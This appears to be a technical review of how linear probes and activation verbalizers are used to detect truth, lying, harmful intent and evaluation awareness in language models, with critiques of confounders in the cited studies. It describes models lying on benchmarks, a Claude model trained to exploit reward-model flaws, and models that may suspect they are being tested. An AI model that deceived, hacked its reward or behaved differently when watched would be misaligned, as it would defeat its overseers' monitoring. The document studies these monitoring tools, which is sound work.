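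In the persona belief test, the model is prompted to play someone like Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora's view. A probe that tracks the persona's beliefs should score 13 higher than 42, and one that tracks truth should do the opposite.

In one example from the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The true reply, (13), has the wrong brackets, and the false reply, [11], has the right ones. Other examples require round brackets, so bracket shape doesn't show which reply is true.

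The table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Pairs of instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
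| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes except the self-description probe scored below chance on compliance, including those left out of the table. The DolusChat probe's AUROC of 0.032 means that it almost always ranked a false answer in the correct brackets above a true answer in the wrong ones. A probe that had learned nothing would score near 0.5, so this one had evidently learned something that tracks following instructions.

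Unlike the other probes, the self-description probe has a deliberately reversed direction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose the sign that worked best in their own experiments. Changing the sign turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so with the opposite sign this probe would score 0.804 with separate prompts and 0.044 on compliance, much like the others.

These results differ across models. The probe trained on DolusChat scored 0.032 on compliance on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3, and 0.355 on Gemma 4. The training data were the same each time. If those data don't distinguish truth from compliance, which of the two the probe learns may depend on how strongly each shows up in a given model's activations.

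### Repairing the training data

In the training data for the chat-format truth probe, users ask for facts, so an answer is true exactly when it complies with the request. The probe could therefore fit the labels by tracking either truth or compliance. The new probe's training data separate the two. In a third of the examples, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks one whose true answer is "Yes", such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. The true answer then disobeys the system prompt. The model also assigns "No" over 99% of the combined probability of the two answers, so these examples separate truth from likelihood as well.

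The two probes are unusually easy to compare because both are logistic regressions on layer 20 of Llama and both use the token that marks the end of the reply. The new data also add a topic, chemical symbols, but a probe trained without it did just as well. The disobedient true answers are therefore probably why the AUROC rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance, and from 0.885 to 0.976 under the shared persona prompt. This is what one would expect from the proof by Kumar and colleagues, in which a few well-placed counterexamples can stop a probe from relying on a correlated feature.

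So a failed probe may show only that its training data didn't distinguish the concept from correlated features. The second probe found a linear encoding of truth separate from compliance in the same layer of Llama where the first probe scored 0.105. Someone who saw only the first probe's score might have concluded that Llama has no such encoding.

The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are weaker evidence than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with these confounders in mind. The persona results are more informative. The new probe was trained on statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with no personas, but it still separated true from false replies about medicine, astronomy and the Moon landing. Its AUROC under the shared prompt was 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. A probe that relied on a combination of surface features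 of its training statements would be unlikely to do this.

It is less clear that the probe detects truth. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so the true answer in their dataset is always the one the assistant would give. It is also nearly always what most educated people believe. The probe could be tracking any of the three, and distinguishing them would require testing it on popular misconceptions that the model shares. This may not matter for a lie detector, because the researchers define a lie as a departure from what the assistant believes. The safest description is that Llama has an encoding related to truth that persists through role-play and disobedience.

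The probe's weakest results also came from fiction. On Llama under the shared prompt, it scored 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and 0.894 for a citizen of the Federation in Star Trek. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 for the wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about ours. The questions may also be harder to label. One is whether a winged horse is a living animal, which depends on the world in question.

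### A probe that passes every test and still fails

On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It scored 1.000 on the personas with separate prompts, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably further confounders they haven't identified.

A probe may also pass a separate test for each of the three known confounders but fail when they are combined, because their effects add up. Suppose its score is the sum of a truth feature with weight 1 and features for likelihood, persona belief and compliance with weight 0.4 each. Every feature is +1 or −1, or 0 when a test doesn't involve it. In a test that reverses likelihood and doesn't involve the other two confounders, a true reply scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a false reply −0.6, so the AUROC is 1. Under the shared persona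 prompt, all three are reversed. A true reply then scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and a false reply 0.2, so the AUROC is 0. A probe can therefore get a perfect AUROC on a confounder test while still relying on the confounder, as long as the truth feature outweighs it in that test.

The probe's follow-up question suggests a different explanation. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist has just said the Moon landing was real, the in-character answer to "Did you lie?" is yes. The probe may therefore be accurately detecting whether a statement is honest for whoever is speaking. The persona belief test might not reveal this, because its prompt only describes what Nora thinks, and the model can still disagree with her.

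A further test could help decide between these explanations by giving the model one of the 15 personas, along with an instruction and examples that make true answers both obedient and likely. Only the persona's belief would then oppose the truth. A score that stayed near 0.171 would favor the explanation from character, while a rise to near 1 would favor the combined confounders.

### One kind of deception or many

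Researchers train most of these probes on one type of dishonesty and test them on several others. If each type has its own representation, a probe could fail on a new one without having learned any confounder. Natarajan and colleagues investigated this with Gemma 2 9B. They kept the design of the instruction probe but rewrote its pair of instructions for 16 types of deception from an older psychological taxonomy, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They also wrote other pairs that varied only the general wording. They tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

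The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single general-purpose probe, chosen on separate validation examples, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When the researchers chose the best type-specific probe for each dataset, the average was 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the original instructions.

The second gain is partly due to hindsight, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing all 16 scores on it. Choosing the highest score would produce some gain even if the probes differed only by luck. To see how much was luck, they split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on the first half. It was also the best on the second half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So the probes differ by more than luck, but the gain of 0.108 is still best read as an upper bound.

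They also created a test set for each of the 16 types, so that the matching probe was known in advance. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked among the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. But many of the probes did well on several of these sets, which suggests that different types share a signal. The probes' scores also formed a few clusters. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, while those from the probe for counterfeits did not cluster with any others. These results suggest that Gemma 2 has more than one representation of deception, but fewer than 16.

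Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes detect an intention to deceive. They cite the finding that, across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. This argument is weak because the instructions define the two classes that the probe learns to separate, while the statements appear in both, so one would expect the instructions to matter more whatever the probe detects.

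Natarajan and colleagues also report a case where the original probe seems to detect something other than deception. On one part of MASK, the honesty benchmark, its AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The same pattern appeared in the compliance test, where a true answer in the wrong brackets got a low honesty score. A probe that used instructions about lying under pressure reached an AUROC of 0.697. Part of the gain from matching probes to types of deception may therefore come from avoiding a confounder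 rather than from finding a separate representation.

The more varied instructions also don't help on every model. When Cooney and colleagues used them to train probes on 31 models, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

### Lies that reverse a probe's scores

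*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of several kinds of lies told by open models. The lies vary in the model's reason for lying and in their subject, which may be the world, the conversation or the model itself. Cooney and colleagues report that the instruction probe and the unrelated-questions classifier both performed close to chance in many of its settings.

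In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) asked whether better probes or other training data would help. They trained probes on DolusChat and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. In the first, the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the second, it knows the user's gender and denies it. In the third, it picks wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics when the context is harmful. In the fourth, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous although it has shown that it knows.

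The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression at two depths of Mistral Small 24B. The last column is a ceiling from a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. This probe uses the model's activations after the model is asked whether its last reply was deceptive.

| Type of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Ceiling at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
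| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer on a hazardous topic | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

More flexible probes did no better on average. Moustafa and colleagues also compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on ordinary activations in Gemma 2 27B, and the sparse autoencoder features did no better on average either. Training on just one type of lie (fabrications, omissions or exaggerations) changed the results, but no type was best throughout, and mixing all three was never best. Adding more kinds of lies to the training data is therefore not a reliable remedy.

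The most surprising result is in the last row, where the probe ranked denials of hazardous knowledge as more honest than honest answers in about 87% of comparisons. A similar result appears in the original benchmark, where the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on the same kind of lie is 0.12. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is the inverse of its representation of denying dangerous knowledge.

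A simpler explanation is that the probe tracks compliance. Developers train models to withhold help with hazardous tasks, so a model that denies knowing how to do one is behaving as trained, while a model that admits it is closer to breaking a rule. A probe that had learned to associate dishonesty with misbehaviour would therefore score the admission as more dishonest than the denial. Von Klinski and colleagues found this weakness in the DolusChat probe on Llama, but they didn't test Mistral, so this is only a guess about Moustafa and colleagues' probe. Reversing the probe's sign would correct the result in the last row but make the one in the first row wrong, and in practice nobody would know beforehand which kind of lie to expect.

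The high ceilings show that activations can separate the two classes in each test set, but not that the model represents all four kinds of lies as lies. A probe trained on half of a test set can use any difference between the lies and honest replies in that set, such as the wording of a denial. Natarajan and colleagues found similar ceilings, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets.

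The third row may also reflect bad labels. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check this part of the benchmark for Llama 3.3 70B. The second model disagreed with the official correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. They are unsure how much this affects the results. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play also apply to the first row, since those lies follow an instruction.

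### Truth probes and unfamiliar wording

Other tests change only the wording of a statement, not the situation around it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like those in its training data. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for all five models. Replacing some words lowered it about as much as restructuring the sentences or translating them into another language and back. The direction must have depended heavily on how the questions were phrased.

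A result like this could mean that the model still represents the paraphrased statement as true in a way the probe didn't learn to detect, or that the model itself represents the statement's truth less reliably. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the second possibility by training and testing new probes on the altered text. If these probes do badly, a mismatch between training and test data can't be the cause.

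They altered true and false statements by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda, the Star Wars character. They then measured how unfamiliar the result was to the model by its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens and P(uᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to each token uᵢ. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. For models with public training data, Haller and colleagues confirmed that text with high perplexity shares fewer phrases with that data.

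Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but AUROC fell as the statements' perplexity rose. The same decline appeared across four datasets and ten models of up to 70 billion parameters. It remained when the test included only exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form, so strange wording made true and false harder to distinguish in the activations even when the model could answer correctly.

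Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn shallow representations of truth. Part of the decline may come from the altered statements themselves, since a typo in a name can remove the information needed to judge a statement, and automatic translation and negation introduce errors. They also asked the model directly whether each statement was true, and on the simple statements its answers deteriorated faster than the probes did. If a model can no longer classify a garbled statement as true, a probe that reads out the model's judgement should fail too. A probe that reconstructs truth from familiar phrases would also fail, so the decline alone doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of probe.

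## Comparing probes with readers that see only the text

Researchers can also compare a probe with a classifier that uses the text instead of the model's activations, such as one that counts words. If the word counter does just as well, the probe's success is no evidence that the model represents the concept. In the invented example, a program that searched the text for weapon words and requests for steps would match the probe's accuracy of 96.5%.

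A tie between a probe and a reader that sees only the text doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. If every harmful request in a dataset contained a weapon word and no harmless one did, a classifier that counted weapon words would score 100%, and a probe that detected the model's own representation of harm couldn't do better.

If the probe outperforms a reader that sees only the text, something in the activations made the concept easier to extract. However, it may only be a better version of a correlated feature, such as one that detects weapons by their rarer names.

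The result also depends on how capable the text-only classifier is. Activations contain no information that the text lacks, so a capable enough classifier can match any probe. A probe that only matches a large language model reading the same text may therefore still have found an explicit encoding. The comparison is most useful when the text-only classifier is too simple to infer the concept.

### Harm probes that learned wording

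Wang and colleagues made this comparison for harm probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They took harmful prompts from public collections such as AdvBench and harmless ones from collections such as Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions. Each probe used the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

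The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction phrasing and trigger words instead of harm.

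Probes also missed most harmful prompts from other collections. Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two collections of harmful prompts detected at most 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. One probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained on the ForbiddenQuestions collection, detected 1.2% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench.

### What this says about the models

A probe that flags no harmful prompts has probably learned a feature that marks them as harmless. ForbiddenQuestions contains mostly questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would label nearly everything in AdvBench harmless.

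A probe can also use punctuation to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the data for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful instructions end in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, a probe that detected only this difference would be right about 82% of the time, and a probe that reads the last token could easily detect it. If Wang and colleagues' data had a similar flaw, it could explain some of their results, because replacing "bomb" with "bread" keeps the ending, while a paraphrase may change it.

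The rewriting experiment has two further weaknesses. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to choose replacements that resembled the original words, and their prompt gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". Some rewrites may therefore have looked like misspelled harmful requests. The researchers also paraphrased only the harmless rewrites, so a probe that treated all unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would have passed that test. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have helped detect such a probe.

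Most of the results come from the last layer, but the choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the failure. In three models, probes detected 23% to 33% of AdvBench prompts from the first layer, 32% to 46% from a middle layer and 34% to 43% from the last. All of these probes learned from the same flawed data. The first-layer probes still scored 94% to 98% on prompts from the collections they had trained on, which suggests that separating those collections takes very little processing.

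When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes don't use this understanding. This is plausible, but they tested the models on the original collections, where vocabulary alone is a good guide to whether a prompt is harmful, rather than on the harmless rewrites. The study is strong evidence about what these probes learned, but much weaker evidence about what the models encode.

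### Harm probes trained on matched vocabulary

If the problem is the training data, probes should do better when the harmful and harmless prompts they are trained on contain the same alarming words. XSTest, the source of the Python example, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful counterparts, such as "How can I kill a person?" In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to train probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt absent from its training data, such as homonyms or figurative language.

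The probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.73, and one that counted single words reached 0.68. Information about harm is evidently easier to extract from the activations than from these simple text features.

But the text-only classifier had a disadvantage because it had to learn which words matter from fewer than 450 prompts. If "assassinate" never appeared in them, the classifier would have no weight for that word, while the model's activation for "assassinate" would probably resemble the one for "kill". Word-count classifiers improve a lot with more examples. Lee and Kondor report that one classifier's AUROC for toxic text rose from 0.84 with 500 labelled examples to 0.90 with about 5,000. With full training sets, word-count classifiers reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks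 (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They did worse on sentiment, where phrases like "not bad" mean the opposite of what their individual words suggest.

The same caution applies to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), where a word-statistics classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse on other datasets than a probe did. Part of the probe's advantage could come from information in the model's activations about which words are similar.

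Tsatsos also tested the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, while the text-only classifier scored 0.64. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe led by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so in some of these cases the label may be wrong rather than the probe. Even so, the probes seem to have partly learned to detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

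Matching harmful and harmless prompts for length matters less than matching their vocabulary. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained harm probes on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and a similar collection of ordinary instructions. AUROC was at least 0.999 on 202 pairs of new prompts with equal word counts. It fell to 0.83–0.96 on prompts from other sources, and to 0.67–0.93 when the harmless prompts came from the alarming part of OR-Bench. The researchers acknowledge that part of the near-perfect score came from differences between the original sources.

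### Keywords in long conversations

A probe can learn a shortcut even when its training data include harmless technical text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that monitor conversations about biological and chemical weapons as a model writes its answers. People label whole conversations, but the probe has to score individual tokens. Earlier training methods give most weight to the highest-scoring part of a conversation, so a probe can do well in training by reacting strongly to a few technical terms. Earlier researchers had added many harmless conversations with such terms to the training data, but the probes still raised false alarms.

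He and colleagues changed the training method. They averaged token scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, then averaged the eight highest-scoring windows. They also added a penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new probe caught about 1.36 times as many harmful conversations as strong earlier probes.

The method is meant to stop a single keyword from determining the result, but the windows overlap, so all eight can contain the same keyword. If one token scores 16 and all the others score 0, up to 16 windows average 1, so the top eight also average 1. The improvement suggests that the probe relies less on keywords, but averaging doesn't guarantee this. He and colleagues report that the probe still has trouble with long expert conversations full of technical terms.

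They also fine-tuned language models to classify the text directly. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe and the text classifier performed about equally well on biology, the probe did better on chemistry, and the text classifier did better on general high-stakes conversations. Because the text classifier is also a language model, these results don't show whether the probe found an explicit encoding of harm.

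In a more revealing experiment, He and colleagues disguised conversations with five ciphers, one of which swaps neighbouring characters. The probe's AUROC on the disguised text was only about 0.60, close to chance. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probe, without retraining, reached about 0.99, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

A word counter trained on plain text couldn't do this, because the enciphered text no longer contains the words it learned. The probe must use what the model has decoded. The probe still might not detect harm itself, since a model that can read the cipher could also activate its ordinary features for weapon vocabulary.

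### Maps and timelines from word vectors

Word counts ignore similarities between words, but static word vectors such as fastText's capture them, because words that tend to appear near the same words get similar vectors. Averaging a text's word vectors gives a description of the text that ignores word order and context. None of the harm studies above used this baseline, but *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used it to re-examine claims about maps and emotions.

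Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2 to predict the coordinates of places and the years when historical figures died. They described the representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz repeated the analysis with averaged word vectors and with Wikipedia entity vectors. Both are fixed, but each entity vector represents one particular place or person. The table covers the places and people that have an entity vector.

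| Representation | R² for latitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 |

A probe can estimate a place's longitude from word vectors because texts about places in the same region share vocabulary. For example, the vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western place names are closer to those for the names of American universities. The probe can combine many such associations into a rough estimate even if nothing in the vectors represents longitude.

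Barenholtz also found that most of the variation in the data is between countries. Guessing that each place is at its country's average latitude gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude, so a high R² is weak evidence of a map. When Barenholtz held out an entire continent, predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the held-out places' average position.

This doesn't show that language models lack maps. Entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice as large. They also have an advantage over a model that has to work out which place a name refers to. Some of Llama's geographic information is also finer than the country level. After Barenholtz removed everything in its activations that a linear method could predict from the country, a new probe's predictions still correlated with latitude within countries at about 0.55. Also removing what static vectors could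 predict from the remainder lowered this only to 0.46. So Llama has some geographic information beyond these baselines, though it is far less precise than the overall R² suggests.

Averaged word vectors also did well on emotions, distinguishing each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. The stories in this test described characters' feelings without naming them, which was meant to ensure that a probe detects the emotion rather than the word for it. But stories about grief that avoid the word "grief" still contain other words that people use in such stories.

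Word vectors distinguished descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, while 25 language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Word vectors did much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUROC of about 0.7, whereas the language models reportedly separated them in every case. This second result is stronger evidence that the models represent something beyond word associations. Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors can't test claims about steering, or about scenarios in which the wording hardly changes but a quantity such as a dose does.

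### The same text in different models

Another approach keeps the text the same and changes the model. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. They applied each original model's harm probes to its new versions without retraining the probes. A classifier that reads only the text would give a request the same score for every version, so any change in a probe's score must come from the model.

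At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. Cao and colleagues infer that the models still distinguish the two when they refuse less. But a probe that relied on the wording of the requests would probably have been just as stable. A probe for detecting long requests also kept 99% of its separation at this position.

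The harm probe's scores at the last token before the answer followed the change in behaviour. In versions that refused less, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other versions. The probe also gave lower scores to the requests that a version went on to answer. Its median AUROC for distinguishing these from refused requests was between 0.70 and 0.96, depending on the model, compared with only 0.45 to 0.68 using the original model's scores for the same requests.

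So this second probe captures something about the model that a text-only classifier would miss, though it may not be harm. In the original models, the probe flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from new sources, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of the alarming but harmless requests in OR-Bench, which chat models tend to refuse. It seems to track the model's inclination to refuse. A probe can therefore outperform a text-only reader by detecting a different concept from the one it was trained to detect.

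### Systems that describe activations in words

Some newer systems use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to describe activations or answer questions about them. They raise the same problem as probes, because a fluent description may contain only what one could learn from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information accessible from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model.

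Researchers tested two systems on benchmark questions, such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts one activation into another run of a language model, while latent interpretation tuning, or LIT, trains a model to answer questions about many activations. The baseline was an ordinary model that received the text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64% accuracy and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both systems. In another test, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and answered the questions from that reconstruction. This method matched LIT on most tasks, so a system that describes activations in words could succeed just by recovering the text.

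To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the model under study facts about invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, LIT identified their countries 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. When the countries and foods were also invented, neither system got any answers right, although the model under study had learned them.

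The most telling test reversed this arrangement, so that the verbalizer knew the invented facts and the model under study didn't. If the systems were reporting the studied model's knowledge, they should have failed, but they gave the verbalizer's own facts with accuracies between 12% and 50%.

Another possible cause of the failures on invented facts is that some facts were hard for any method to extract. Activations for a name need not contain everything the model could recall about that person. When Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on a larger set of invented people, its accuracy was only 18% to 38%, with at most ten possible answers per question.

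*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a different system, developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One part describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the final systems recover 60% to 80% of the activations' variance.

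A description could help reconstruct an activation by repeating the input, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description contains information a reader of the input couldn't get. Some descriptions do quote sentences from the input. Descriptions also often include false details about the text, although their general themes are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their tests of whether the descriptions are informative.

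Researchers have used the descriptions to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned the suspicion. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, the rate of indicated suspicion fell or stayed the same. This result is weak evidence of privileged information, because someone reading only the prompts could also tell which ones looked more like tests.

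Changing the activations is a better test. The researchers computed a direction from prompts that told Claude it was being tested and added it to the activations on other prompts. The descriptions then mentioned testing more often, even on exam questions where Claude's answers did not. A reader who saw only the prompts could not have predicted this change. The result shows that the system can detect a signal the researchers planted, but not that it correctly identifies suspicions that arise naturally.

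In another experiment, a prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted both the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the original activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. The description must have captured something that affected the answer.

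The system's most striking success is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training. The developers had taught it about these flaws using documents about an invented Oxford study. AI agents used an autoencoder to discover the cause of the model's behaviour without access to those documents. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, which did not appear in the autoencoder's training text.

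But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both parts of the autoencoder began as copies of the Haiku model that had learned about the study. The descriptions might therefore come from the autoencoder's own memory, as the verbalizers' answers did in Li and colleagues' reversed experiment. Either source would show an auditor what the model had learned, but only information from the activations would show that the model was using that knowledge while answering. Applying the same autoencoder to a version of Haiku 3.5 that had never seen the documents could help identify the source. If the descriptions still mentioned the Oxford study, the information would have to come from the autoencoder.

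## Subtracting the correlated features and testing what is left

Comparing a probe's accuracy with a word counter's can obscure what the activations contribute, because the two can be equally accurate while relying on different information. Researchers can instead give a probe the suspected correlated features and measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions.

### What the activations add

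Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes. One receives only a baseline S, such as a list of correlated features, and the other receives S together with the activation h. If performance is in bits, the gap between them estimates a conditional form of V-information:

I_V(h → Z | S) = H_V(Z | S) − H_V(Z | S, h)

Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and a weapon word appears in 80 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones. In Model A, the only relevant entry of the activation is 1 for the 20 harmful requests without a weapon word and 0 for the rest. In Model B, the only relevant entry detects weapon words.

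| The probe receives | Accuracy, Model A | Accuracy, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon-word feature | 80% | 80% |
| The activations | 60% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 80% |

Model A's activations add 10 points (0.36 bits) to the score of the weapon-word feature, and Model B's add nothing. Comparing the activations alone with the baseline would have given the opposite impression, because Model A's score 20 points below it.

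This method helps to explain why Hewitt and Liang's linear probes for parts of speech did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Compared with ELMo's initial word vectors, the first layer provided 0.20 bits more information and the second 0.16. When Hewitt and colleagues also gave the probes those word vectors, the first layer added 0.21 bits and the second 0.20, so most of the first layer's lead over the second came from information about the word itself.

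A gain is harder to interpret when the concept is harm. Model A's extra entry might represent harm or something else that those 20 requests have in common, such as an elderly relative. Researchers can subtract only the correlated features that someone has named, so any others stay in the remainder.

A probe's mistakes can suggest other correlated features to subtract. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected 50 false positives for a concept, trained a deliberately misaligned probe on them, and compared the original probe with the misaligned one to see how heavily the original relied on correlated features.

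### When subtraction leaves nothing

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that identified with 100% accuracy whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). They then used a regression to remove everything in the activations that could be predicted from the question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the response. A new probe on the remainder scored about 33.5%, where chance was 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation between reasoning types came entirely from format.

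But this result was practically guaranteed. Each type of question came from its own benchmark, so labeling the questions by source was the same as labeling them by type of reasoning. Removing the source makes the average activation the same for all three types, which leaves a linear probe with essentially nothing to use. This would happen even if Qwen had a perfect variable for deduction, so the 33.5% is no evidence that it lacks one. The original 100% is also poor evidence that Qwen has such a variable, since the probe could have reached it by detecting the source.

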